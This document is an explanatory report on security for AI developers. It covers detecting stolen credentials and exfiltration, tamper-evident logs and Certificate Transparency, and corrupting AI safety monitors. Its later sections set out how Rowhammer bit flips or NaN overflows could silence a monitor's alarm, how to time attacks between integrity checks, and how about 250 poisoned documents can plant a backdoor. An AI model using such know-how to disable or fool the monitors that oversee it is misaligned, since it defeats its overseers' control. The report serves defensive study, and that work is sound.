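| Anthropic's evaluations | access to other organisations' systems | up to about three months | a review prompted by OpenAI |

These figures don't show how long a typical theft goes unnoticed, because companies rarely announce thefts they catch within the hour, and nobody can report an undiscovered theft. The total number of incidents is uncertain for the same reason. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar asks whether Anthropic can now affirm that its three evaluation incidents were the only ones among the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

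Anthropic argues that it would notice if its models were behaving badly on a large scale. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objects that Anthropic failed to notice these incidents until another company's trouble prompted it to look. He has a point, because the absence of an alarm is evidence of safety only if the monitor would probably have raised one had something been wrong.

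In the contractors' case, finding the misuse took far longer than stopping it. Halving the response time would have ended the misuse 45 minutes sooner, while halving the time to detection would have ended it about ten days sooner, if "several weeks" means three.

Such delays are long enough to steal model weights. At 1 megabyte a second, a thief could send out about 780 gigabytes in nine days, more than five times the size of the example model after 14-fold compression. In three weeks, the thief could send out 1.8 of the uncompressed model's 2 terabytes. Developers presumably watch their weights more closely than METR watched its free credits, but an egress limit meant to give monitors time still has to allow for a realistic detection delay.

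### Where to set the alarm

The table quantifies the trade-off between late detection and false alarms for an example account whose legitimate use has a standard deviation of $25,000 a day. It shows how often an organisation with 100 such accounts would get a false alarm, and how likely it would be to catch a thief who spends $28,600 a day on one of them.

| Threshold above the average | False alarms a year, 100 accounts | Chance of catching the thief in 21 days |
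|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | about 5,800 | nearly 100% |
| 2 standard deviations | about 830 | 99% |
| 3 standard deviations | about 49 | 49% |
| 4 standard deviations | about 1 | 4% |

Two standard deviations looks like a good compromise, with a little over two false alarms a day. But the 99 percent figure holds only if somebody investigates each alarm properly, and people who keep finding nothing wrong start to expect false alarms. Anthropic gives an example from its training process, where automated monitors flagged faulty tasks but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use for longer. The company is now making it harder to dismiss a flag.

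An adversary who knows the threshold can also spend less to avoid detection. With the threshold at three standard deviations, a thief spending $2,500 a day would raise the expected number of alarms on the account from about 0.5 to 0.7 a year. Over a year, the thief would take more than $900,000, 1.5 times what METR lost. Moonshot's distillation accounts were similarly hard to identify by volume.

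The defender can respond by adding up the use over many days. If the thief takes *d* dollars a day, the stolen total after *n* days is *dn*. Random variation in the honest total grows more slowly, in proportion to the square root of *n*, because high and low days partly cancel out. With a daily standard deviation of *s*, the theft therefore reaches three standard deviations of the total when

n = (3s ÷ d)²

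For METR's thief, the formula gives a time to detection of about a week. A thief taking $2,500 a day would go undetected for 900 days and take $2.25 million. Halving the rate of theft quadruples the time to detection, so the total stolen doubles. The formula underestimates the time to detection because it assumes that the normal average is known exactly and that each day's use is independent of the last. In practice, a large evaluation can raise legitimate use for weeks.

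Better information improves detection more than a better threshold does. If METR's staff had to label every request with the evaluation it belonged to, even a small unlabelled request would be suspicious, although a thief who knew the labels could copy them. Decoy keys, like the honeypots in RAND's SL3 benchmark, would also produce very few false alarms.

### Limits that work without an alarm

A spending cap makes the provider refuse further requests once a key reaches its limit. A $50,000 cap would have limited the theft from METR to that amount, even if nobody had looked at the account. METR added spending alerts instead, which work only if somebody responds. Because a cap can interrupt a legitimate evaluation, an organisation with METR's needs has to set it fairly high. The three developers in Mexico could have set theirs at a few hundred dollars.

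Short-lived keys limit how long an attacker can use a stolen one. At the average daily rate, a key that expired after a day would have been worth about $28,600 to METR's attacker. But the attacker had kept a way back into the server and could have returned each day for the new key. METR has shortened the life of its credentials, but short-lived credentials protect an organisation only if the attacker can't reach the place where they are issued or stored.

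Separate environments limit what a thief can reach. Anthropic now requires outside organisations that test its models' hacking abilities to keep API keys outside the test environment, so that an intruder there doesn't get a key. It has also cut the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and its computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default.

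Converting his notes into PDFs would not have helped Ding if the software had blocked uploads by destination, because it would not have needed to recognise what he was sending. But his personal account was on Google's own cloud service, so the software would have had to distinguish employees' private accounts from the company's. He could also have avoided the block by photographing his screen.

None of these limits works if the owner sets it up wrongly. METR's barrier between sensitive and other data failed in May because someone had put sensitive data on the wrong side of it. Anthropic therefore wants testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. Software can also be designed to block access, rather than grant it, when something fails. If the login check on the METR researcher's server had failed that way, it would have locked the researcher out, and they would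 have noticed the same day.

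## Logs that an intruder tries to rewrite

When METR concluded that the hackers of May 2026 had read nothing private, it had to assume that its records were true and complete. But an intruder who controls a machine can usually edit its log. A tamper-evident log lets readers detect later changes or deletions, although it doesn't prevent them. Cryptographers have had to keep extending the technique because each protection left intruders another way to tamper undetected.

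### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, the logger computes a value for each entry from the entry itself and the value before it:

value(n) = hash(value(n − 1), entry n)

Suppose an intruder changes the byte counter's record of a 2-terabyte transfer to 2 gigabytes. Anyone who recalculates the chain will get a different value for that entry and for every later one. But the intruder can also recalculate the chain and store the new values. The log will then look correct to anyone who hasn't kept a copy of an old value.

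The logger can give each entry a code that nobody can compute without a secret key. But the logger needs the key to write entries, so an intruder who takes over the machine will find the key there.

### Erasing old keys

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, dealt with the stolen key by making the logger replace it after every entry. They had first set out the design in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. Each key is the hash of the one before:

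key(n + 1) = hash(key n)

The logger then deletes key *n* beyond recovery. An intruder who arrives after entry 1,040 finds key 1,041 but can't work backwards to key 1,040, because nobody can reverse the hash. AMD's chain of firmware secrets used the same property. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and derives the others from it when it checks the log. As with AMD's root secret, someone who steals that first key can forge everything.

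The logger also encrypts each entry with a key derived in the same way, so an intruder can't read what the log already contains about the break-in. The trusted machine can give an auditor the keys to only certain types of entry, and the auditor can read those entries but not change them.

### Deleting the last entries

An intruder who can't alter the incriminating entries may delete them. Suppose entries 1,001 to 1,040 record the break-in. After deleting them, the intruder would need key 1,001 to continue the log without a gap, but the logger has erased that key. The first valid entry the intruder can write is number 1,041, so the missing 40 entries are obvious.

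The intruder could instead write nothing more and pretend the machine crashed after entry 1,000. Schneier and Kelsey therefore have the logger end every log with a closing record and erase the last key. An intruder can't forge a closing record at an earlier point. The logger also registers each new log with the trusted machine, so the intruder can't delete the whole file and claim it never existed.

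If a log runs for years, a closing record comes too late to be much use. The logger can instead send the trusted machine a regular signal with the current entry number and chain value, and a missing signal raises an alarm. With hourly signals, an intruder can remove at most the last hour of entries without contradicting a value that the trusted machine already holds. Even then, the next signal will be missing or inconsistent, so the owner learns that something happened but doesn't get the entries back.

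The owner needs hardware that can't erase the entries to keep the entries themselves. Schneier and Kelsey mention Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who hunted a hacker in the 1980s and attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. They also point out that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine could send each entry there as soon as it writes it. Servers in a modern data centre usually have such a connection and forward their logs to a central collector. To change the forwarded entries, an intruder has to attack the collector or be one of the people who run it.

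### Merkle trees

Schneier and Kelsey assume that the logger is honest until somebody takes it over, but Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) assumes that whoever runs the log may be dishonest from the start. After every new entry, the logger has to sign and publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the entire log up to that point. Auditors collect these commitments and demand proof that the log still matches them.

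With a hash chain, such a proof can be enormous, because the auditor has to follow the chain from the entry in question to the latest value. Crosby and Wallach use a Merkle tree instead, which combines hashes in pairs. For a log with eight entries, the logger hashes each entry to get h1 to h8 and then computes:

- h12 = hash(h1, h2), and in the same way h34, h56 and h78
- h1234 = hash(h12, h34) and h5678 = hash(h56, h78)
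- root = hash(h1234, h5678)

The logger signs the root. To prove that entry 6 is in the log, it sends the auditor the entry and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The auditor then does the following:

1. Hash entry 6 to get h6.
2. Combine h5 and h6 to get h56.
3. Combine h56 and h78 to get h5678.
4. Combine h1234 and h5678, and compare the result with the signed root.

If the logger had changed entry 6, the result would differ. Finding a false entry that produces the same root would take an impossible amount of computing.

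Eight entries need three hashes because 8 is 2³, and every doubling of the log adds one more. A log of about a billion entries (2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824) therefore needs 30. The usual hash is 32 bytes long, so the proof takes up

30 × 32 = 960 bytes

A hash chain's values for the same log would take up 34 gigabytes. Crosby and Wallach's own comparison uses a log of 80 million events. To prove that a randomly chosen event is in that log, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

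### Comparing the log with its own past

The auditor also has to know that today's log contains everything that was in last week's. Suppose last week's log had six entries, and the auditor kept its root, hash(h1234, h56). The log now has eight entries. The logger sends h1234, h56 and h78, and the auditor checks that the first two give the old root and that all three give the new one. If they do, the first six entries have not changed. If the logger has altered entry 2 since last week, h1234 is different, and the logger can't find hashes that give both roots.

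Crosby and Wallach call their version a history tree, because anyone who holds it can reconstruct its earlier states by ignoring later entries. They also designed a way to delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that no others were deleted. Companies that have promised to erase customers' data after a fixed time need a method like this. The prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing.

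These proofs protect the log only if somebody asks for them. Whoever controls the logger can safely tamper with an entry if they know nobody will check it. Crosby and Wallach's design therefore needs at least one incorruptible auditor. Everyone who submits an entry must also pass the resulting commitment to auditors at once, in case whoever controls the logger later persuades them to help hide it.

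### Showing different readers different logs

A dishonest administrator can still keep two logs. The administrator shows the engineers a log that includes the 2-terabyte transfer, because they would notice if it were missing, and shows the auditors a log that omits it. Both logs have valid signatures and pass every test described so far. An engineer and an auditor can detect this fraud, known as a split view, only by comparing the roots of their logs.

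Witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed for a log. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness signs a new root only after checking a proof that the new log extends the old one. One honest witness is enough to show that nobody has rewritten the log it sees, but readers need signatures from several witnesses to rule out a split view.

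Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures before accepting a new root. Two conflicting logs would need eight signatures between them. An honest witness signs only one of the two, so at least three of the five would have to be dishonest. If readers required only three signatures, one dishonest witness would be enough. But requiring four means readers can't accept any new root while two witnesses are offline.

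### Certificate Transparency

The largest public test of these ideas is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browsers used to trust every approved authority without further evidence. According to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*, an attacker broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011 and issued more than 500 false certificates, which somebody then used to intercept traffic from Iran.

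Authorities now submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. A log replies with a signed receipt, a promise to add the certificate within a set time. Google's Chrome browser accepts a certificate only if it has receipts from two logs, or three if it is valid for more than 180 days, and the logs must have at least two operators between them. Site owners can then search the logs for certificates they never asked for. The logs exposed the Chinese authority WoSign, which had backdated certificates, and the American company Symantec, which had wrongly issued thousands, and browsers stopped trusting both.

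A copy of Chrome that hasn't received a new list of approved logs for 70 days stops checking for receipts, so that an outdated list doesn't block honest sites. An attacker could therefore disable the check by blocking a victim's updates for ten weeks.

### How the logs themselves failed

Monitors have caught faulty logs as well as faulty authorities. On 30 June 2021, the monitoring program Cert Spotter calculated a root for the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022, and it didn't match the root the log had signed. Andrew Ayer, who runs the program, describes this in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). He traced the fault to a single entry and flipped each bit of its hash in turn until the result fitted the tree. One bit had changed, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

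The operator couldn't repair the log, because the signed root was already public and no possible entry would match the damaged hash. Browsers had to retire the log. Web users noticed nothing, since every affected certificate also had a receipt from another log.

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and October 2025. A failure was fatal if browsers had to stop relying on the log.

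| Failure | Number | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Log promised to add a certificate and never did | 6 | 6 |
| Log added certificates too late | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Log signed a root inconsistent with its others | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong entry | 1 | 1 |
| Possible theft of the signing key | 1 | 1 |

Ayer lists no operator who falsified a log on purpose, although he couldn't establish the cause of four failures. He says the checks, which were meant to catch malicious logs, have in practice caught innocent mistakes. For example, the Spanish operator Izenpe accidentally produced a split view in 2016 by using its real signing key for a test.

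These catches are good evidence that the mathematics and the monitors work, but weaker evidence that they would catch an adaptive adversary. Nobody tried to hide the problems in the Izenpe and Yeti logs, whereas someone who wanted to deceive a single victim would show the false log only to that victim.

The stolen key is the only failure that Ayer attributes to a security breach. In May 2020 an intruder entered one of DigiCert's logs through a flaw in its management software. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, wrote for the company that the intruder probably hadn't noticed the signing key, but that DigiCert couldn't prove it and would assume the key had been compromised. He proposed trusting the log only up to the last root signed before the break-in. DigiCert had this definite cutoff because the log signed roots regularly.

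Chrome retired DigiCert Log Server 2 too. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) explains that Chrome can't tell accidental misbehaviour from deliberate misbehaviour, so it treats nearly every incident as deliberate. This is a sensible rule, but an organisation can follow it only if it has other logs to fall back on. Removing DigiCert's log altogether, including its old receipts, would have broken millions of certificates.

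Monitoring logs also requires people to respond to alerts. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) reports that Chrome's system checks in near real time whether Certificate Transparency logs are available, complete and consistent. Security engineers take turns handling incidents and aim to respond within 24 hours.

Ayer thinks simpler software would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. Most of the trouble came from logs that issued receipts before storing the certificate, and from general-purpose databases. A log never needs a database's commands for changing and deleting records, so he recommends fixed files instead. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, reports that three operators had approved logs of this newer kind by November 2025. Until then, Chrome had required every certificate to have a receipt from an older-style log as well, partly in case several of the newer logs failed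 together.

### Witnesses in 2025 and 2026

Chrome's rules for certificates rely on several log operators and on monitors, and don't require witness signatures. Witnessing has developed mainly around other logs, such as those that record software releases. Transparency.dev describes 15 small devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, that custodians around the world look after. One team at Google is responsible for all of them, so they count as a single party for trust purposes, and Transparency.dev wants more independent witnesses.

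Progress since then has been slow. In the spring of 2026, Google was running development and staging witnesses (staging is a rehearsal for real service) but was still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* also lists a testing and a staging witness. Anyone who wants a quorum of independent, dependable witnesses may have to recruit some of them.

Web certificates may get something similar by another route. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) sets out a plan for Merkle Tree Certificates, which stay small even though post-quantum signatures are large. The authority signs one root for possibly millions of certificates, and each website sends browsers a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. An authority can't issue such a certificate without logging it. This should end broken promises by log operators, the largest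 group of fatal failures in Ayer's table.

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) is the draft of the standard. Other organisations can act as cosigners, which check the tree and sign it too. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) announced that Chrome would take applications for test cosigners from July 2026. Google is testing the certificates with the network company Cloudflare. It plans to bring in established log operators in early 2027 and further authorities later that year.

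### A perfect record of false readings

A tamper-evident log protects an entry only after the entry is written. Schneier and Kelsey state that once an attacker takes over a machine, it will record whatever the attacker wants. Witnesses don't prevent this because they don't check the contents of entries.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while replaying recorded normal readings to the operators. A tamper-evident log of those readings would have shown no tampering, because the readings were already false when they were logged.

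Attested hardware can show which program wrote the log entries, but the entries are only as accurate as the data the program receives. A better remedy is a second record made somewhere the intruder doesn't control. If a server's log shows 2 gigabytes leaving but the network switch next to it recorded 2 terabytes, one of the records is wrong. An intruder who knows about both logs has to falsify them consistently as the entries are written, because neither log can be changed later.

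### Records of AI development

AI developers have begun to want such records of their own work. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap also includes the central, AI-searched logs from the company's policy as a goal, under the name "eyes on everything". The company hopes to use them to detect theft and sabotage, and to make sure that nobody has manipulated its models' training.

The target date is 1 January 2027, the same date Anthropic gave in May 2026. Its October update reported neither completion nor delay. Anthropic expects to reach the goal by the time its systems can fully automate the work of large research teams. It considers such automation plausible as soon as early 2027, so there is little room for delay.

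Central records are easy to search, but they give a dishonest administrator a single place to edit. The earlier steps apply here too: chaining the entries, erasing old keys, and sending signed roots to someone outside the team that runs the log.

The AI that reads the records is another weak point, because the people and models under suspicion write much of what it reads. They could include text meant to mislead it, like the prompt injections that beat most of the 12 published defences. Anthropic has compared an automated attack system with the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to get past the filters against biological weapons. According to Anthropic, the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. A similar system could try to hide simulated sabotage from the AI that searches the logs, and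 the share that went undetected would be more informative than a list of what the monitor has caught.

### What an outsider could check

An AI company can't publish its development records, which are full of trade secrets and private data, but it could send the root hash of these records to outside witnesses every few minutes. The root is 32 bytes long and reveals practically nothing about the entries. If an incident came to light a month later, investigators could request the relevant entries and check them against the root the witnesses received on the day of the incident. A match would show that the company hadn't rewritten the entries since then. Even a competitor could serve as a witness, since it would see only hashes and would have little reason to help with a cover-up.

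Proofs for single entries reveal slightly more, because they include the hash of a neighbouring entry. If that entry is short, someone can guess its contents, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.

An outsider can detect altered records more easily than missing ones. Checking a random sample of entries doesn't help, because the sample can't include events that nobody recorded. One answer is to require a record before an action can proceed, as Chrome does when it rejects website certificates that lack proof of submission to a public log. Similarly, a computing cluster could block a training run unless there is proof that a description of the run is in the log.

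Defenders can also compare the logs' totals with somebody else's figures. If the logs account for 9 million hours of chip time and the cloud provider billed for 10 million, a tenth of the computing is unexplained. This comparison would expose a large secret training run but not a small change to a training file. The signatures on Anthropic's internal token traffic could also help check the logs of a model's outputs.

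Outsiders also need access to inspect the logs. Anthropic has promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access than external testers usually get. It set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such access, including who pays the evaluators and what protects their independence. An evaluator who writes down the log's current root before leaving can check on the next visit whether anybody has changed the earlier records.

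## Altering the monitor through memory faults and poisoned data

Some monitors are themselves AI models, including the one that Anthropic wants to use to search its development records and many of the filters that screen users' requests. Developers test such a monitor before deploying it, then assume that the running monitor is the one that passed. An attacker could change the monitor's weights after the tests, or corrupt its training data beforehand so that the weights contain a weakness the tests don't look for. Developers therefore need to protect the integrity of a monitor's weights as well as their secrecy. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of tampering, though on models that weren't monitors.

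### How reading memory can change it

Computer memory holds each bit as an electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory chip refreshes it many times a second. The bits sit in rows, and opening one row to read it slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program opens the same row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. Engineers call this Rowhammer.

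The program only reads memory it is allowed to use and never writes to the row it damages, so the usual limits on where a program may write don't stop it. Researchers discovered the effect in ordinary computers' memory more than a decade ago, and manufacturers responded with chips that track the rows accessed most often and refresh their neighbours early. But these chips can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly got around them.

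In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits this way in the memory of a separate graphics card. They tested three Nvidia GPUs: an RTX A6000 in a workstation, an RTX 3080 in a laptop and an A100 in the cloud. They tested four memory banks on each GPU for about 30 hours per bank, and found eight flipped bits on the A6000 and none on the others. A flip on the A6000 required opening a row at least 12,300 times within a refresh period of about 23 milliseconds.

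Their attacker is an ordinary user who takes turns with the victim on the same GPU, as some cloud services allow. The team also assumed that error-correcting memory, which can repair flipped bits, was off.

### What one bit can do

The team tested the flips on five image classification models. They tried four of the flips 50 times each, hitting a different weight every time, and reported the worst result. Two of the flips reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80 percent to below 0.1 percent, about the same as guessing among its 1,000 categories. The other two had almost no effect.

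The difference comes from the way computers store numbers. These models used a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent *E* and ten for a fraction *F*. For ordinary positive numbers, the value is

2^(E − 15) × (1 + F ÷ 1,024)

The number 0.5 has an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary, and a fraction of 0. The table shows how 0.5 changes when a bit flips in any one of the three positions the team hit.

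| Bit that flips | E | F | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14 (01110) | 0 | 0.5 |
| lowest bit of the fraction | 14 (01110) | 1 | 0.5005 |
| seventh-lowest bit of the fraction | 14 (01110) | 64 | 0.53125 |
| top bit of the exponent | 30 (11110) | 0 | 32,768 |

Most of the weights are smaller than 1, so a weight of 32,768 dominates everything the layer calculates. An attacker needs few attempts to hit a suitable weight. With one of the two damaging flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99 percent of the models' accuracy on average.

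Suppose a monitor gives each request a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm above 0.5. If the flipped bit belongs to the threshold, the threshold becomes 32,768 and no score can trigger the alarm. A damaged weight can also disable the alarm. The largest number the format can hold is 65,504, so the calculation may overflow to infinity and end in NaN ("not a number"). Computers treat "NaN is greater than 0.5" as false, so a program that blocks requests scoring above 0.5 would let everything through. The programmer can prevent this by letting a request through only if its score is at most 0.5. That comparison is also false for NaN, so a monitor that outputs NaN would block every request, and its owner would soon notice.

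A developer can catch such crude damage by regularly sending the monitor a few requests that should trigger an alarm. An attacker who knows about these test requests needs a change that leaves them working but makes the monitor miss something else. This is much harder with a handful of bit flips in places the attacker didn't choose. It may still be possible, since Lin and colleagues cite other research in which flipped bits planted hidden weaknesses in models.

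### Error correction and the attacks that followed

Error-correcting memory, or ECC, stores extra bits that the hardware uses to check the data. According to the team's later measurements, the A6000 keeps a one-byte code for every 16 bytes. When the GPU reads the data, it recalculates the code and compares:

1. If one bit has flipped, the mismatch points to that bit, and the hardware flips it back.
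2. If two bits have flipped, the mismatch points to no single bit, so the hardware reports an error it can't repair.
3. If three bits have flipped, the mismatch can look like a single flip somewhere else. The hardware then changes a fourth bit and counts the error as corrected.

GPUHammer produced only single-bit flips, so error-correcting code (ECC) would have stopped it. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6.5 percent of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent. ECC would need about 130 gigabytes of extra memory for the example model's 2 terabytes. Nvidia advised customers in July 2025 to turn ECC on, as The Hacker News (2025) reported.

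In 2026 three independent research teams went beyond damaging a model. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* quotes one researcher saying that bit flips on the GPU gave access to all of the main processor's memory, and so to the whole machine. An intruder with that much control can rewrite a monitor or its logs directly. Sims wrote in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC could only slow such attacks. But Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) state in *GPUThor* that ECC still stopped all of them, and then set out to defeat it with a more intense attack.

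The table gives their comparison of the five attacks on the A6000 with ECC off.

| Attack | Flipped bits per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 |

With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. When the team turned ECC on, four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the hardware couldn't repair and one that it "corrected" wrongly without reporting a failure. The team used errors of both types to take control of the host computer. ECC detected the double flips too late to prevent this, because programs could keep using the damaged data for about 10 milliseconds before the GPU shut them down.

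The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack worked on four types of card with ECC on. The GPUThor paper supports this only for the A6000. The other three were in the cloud, where the provider didn't let the team turn ECC on.

Even an error that ECC handles properly can help an attacker, because on these cards it stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues caused about one such error an hour. At the typical repair time for a cloud machine, a GPU under this attack would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day. A developer who runs a monitor on that GPU has to decide in advance what happens to requests while it is down. If they pass unchecked, crashing the monitor helps the attacker as much as corrupting it.

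Nvidia changed its advice in August 2026. It now warns that ECC is not a complete defence by itself and that a driver update can't fully fix a hardware problem, according to a summary by OSG (2026), an American network that shares computing among research institutions. Nvidia also advises customers to review who shares each GPU and to turn on the IOMMU, a component that restricts which parts of the main memory a GPU can reach. The IOMMU blocked the takeover that used double flips, though not the one that used the wrongly corrected error. It protects the host computer but not a monitor's weights in the GPU's own memory.

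Customers should also watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. An attack like GPUThor causes far more single bit flips than multiple ones, so the count of corrected errors should rise well before more serious errors occur. But the counter largely stops after a few thousand errors, and the hardware doesn't replace faulty rows in response to errors it wrongly treats as corrected. An alarm therefore has to react to the early rise, even though ageing memory will set off some false alarms.

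These attacks have worked only on some cards with GDDR6, a type of memory common in workstations. GPUThor flipped no bits on the newer GDDR6 cards that the team tested, or on any with HBM, the memory in the data-centre GPUs that run the largest models, but the team can't rule out that a better attack would succeed on them. A small monitor may well run on a cheaper card than the model it watches, which would make it more exposed. The simplest precaution is to give the monitor its own GPU, since an attacker who can't run programs on a GPU can't hammer its memory.

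### Why a signature at loading isn't enough

A developer can sign a hash of a model's weights. The server that loads the weights recomputes the hash and refuses to start if the two differ. This detects any change to the file on disk or in transit to the server. But the server checks the weights only once, and a monitor may then run for months. If a bit flips in memory after loading, the file on disk and its signature are still correct. Attestation also misses such a change when it covers only the software that the machine started with.

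The server can close most of this gap by hashing the weights in memory again at intervals. Suppose a monitor has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, or 16 gigabytes, and its GPU can hash 100 gigabytes a second. That speed is an assumption for illustration, and the real figure depends on the chip and the software. Each check then takes 0.16 seconds. If the monitor judges 1,000 requests a second, the costs are:

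| Time between checks | Share of the GPU's time | Requests judged between checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.004% | 3.6 million |
| 1 minute | 0.3% | 60,000 |
| 1 second | 16% | 1,000 |

Checking the hash every minute looks practical. If a check fails, the server can reload the weights and judge the last minute's requests again, provided it has kept them. The hash should also cover the monitor's program and its alarm threshold.

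An attacker who knows the schedule will attack just after a check, so the server should vary the times. A Rowhammer attacker will find it hard to undo the damage before the next check, because a vulnerable memory cell generally flips in only one direction. But an intruder who controls the whole server can restore the weights in time or report a correct hash, so checking the weights from inside the same machine offers little protection.

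### How few documents it takes

A signature shows that nobody has changed the weights since the developer signed them, but the weights may already have been flawed by then. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data to give the model a weakness, such as a backdoor. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because their inputs don't contain the trigger.

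When researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, a large dataset seemed to offer developers some protection. For the example model's 20 trillion tokens, that share would be about 12 million documents of the length used in the experiment below.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the poisoned share of the training data hardly matters. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text for the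 two smaller sizes and repeated every setting three times, for 72 models in total.

A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

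In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. The team trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The result held even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The model behaved normally when a request contained no trigger or only a similar phrase.

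The models in this study all generated text, and none was a monitor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a similar number of poisoned examples would make a classifier ignore a particular kind of misuse. The nearest evidence is an earlier experiment they cite, in which about 100 poisoned examples made a language model treat chosen phrases as negative. Someone could plausibly teach a monitor to treat a chosen phrase as harmless in the same way, especially since developers often make monitors by fine-tuning a language model on labelled examples.

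The team also didn't check whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. All the behaviours tested were simple, and more complicated ones may need more poisoned examples. The largest model was about 77 times smaller than the trillion-weight example model, so the study doesn't show whether 250 documents would be enough for a model that size.

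### Finding the poison

A developer who suspects a backdoor can't practically test every possible trigger. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 125 trillion possible combinations, which would take about four years to test at a million a second. Searching the training data for poisoned documents is more promising. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose these documents first, so the defender can inspect the data and the finished model afterwards. The order was the opposite in the tests of the 12 published defences, where the attacker could study each defence before attacking it.

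The advantage is greatest for a small dataset, because people can read all of it. At 30 seconds per example, one person working full-time could check a monitor's fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples in about five months, whereas nobody could read 260 billion tokens. The reader would notice gibberish but might overlook an example of misuse with the wrong label, particularly if the labelling instructions are ambiguous. Filtering has gaps too. Souly and colleagues cite a method that teaches a model a response that never appears in the training data.

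Developers also need to control where the training examples come from. A filter that they regularly retrain on recent traffic gets part of its training data from the people it monitors. Limiting the number of examples per account would make poisoning harder, but Alibaba's distillation campaign used pools of thousands of accounts, and an attacker with 250 accounts would need only one example from each. Taking labels from trusted staff, and using customers' data only after someone has reviewed it, is safer.

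### Two monitors that disagree

A second monitor, built separately, can reveal tampering without anyone having to know how it happened. The table compares it with the other defences.

| Defence | Change it detects | What an attacker who knows of it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed weights, checked at loading | an altered file | change the weights in memory, poison the training data or steal the signing key |
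| Repeated checks in memory | an alteration that lasts until the next check | act between checks or take over the server |
| Error-correcting memory | one or two flipped bits in a block | cause three flips in one block, or settle for crashing the monitor |
| Control over training data | suspicious examples, or ones from unknown sources | disguise the poison or corrupt a trusted source |
| A second monitor | any change that makes the two disagree | fool or corrupt both |

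Suppose two monitors each raise 1,000 false alarms a day, as in the introduction's example, and their errors are independent, so almost none of the alarms coincide. If a flipped bit silences one monitor, the missing alarms make the fault obvious within minutes.

A backdoor is harder to spot. The poisoned monitor suppresses alarms only when the trigger is present, so its daily alarm count looks normal. The evidence is a few extra alarms from the other monitor, mixed in with 1,000 false ones. Someone has to examine the cases where the two monitors disagree, and searching those cases for unusual recurring phrases helps.

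The two monitors also have to be different enough to fail separately. If a developer fine-tunes both from the same language model, a backdoor in that model may end up in both. If both are trained on the same labelled examples, any poisoned ones reach both, and if both run on one GPU, a single memory error can stop both. Even without tampering, a request worded to get past one monitor may also get past the other if the two were trained on similar data.

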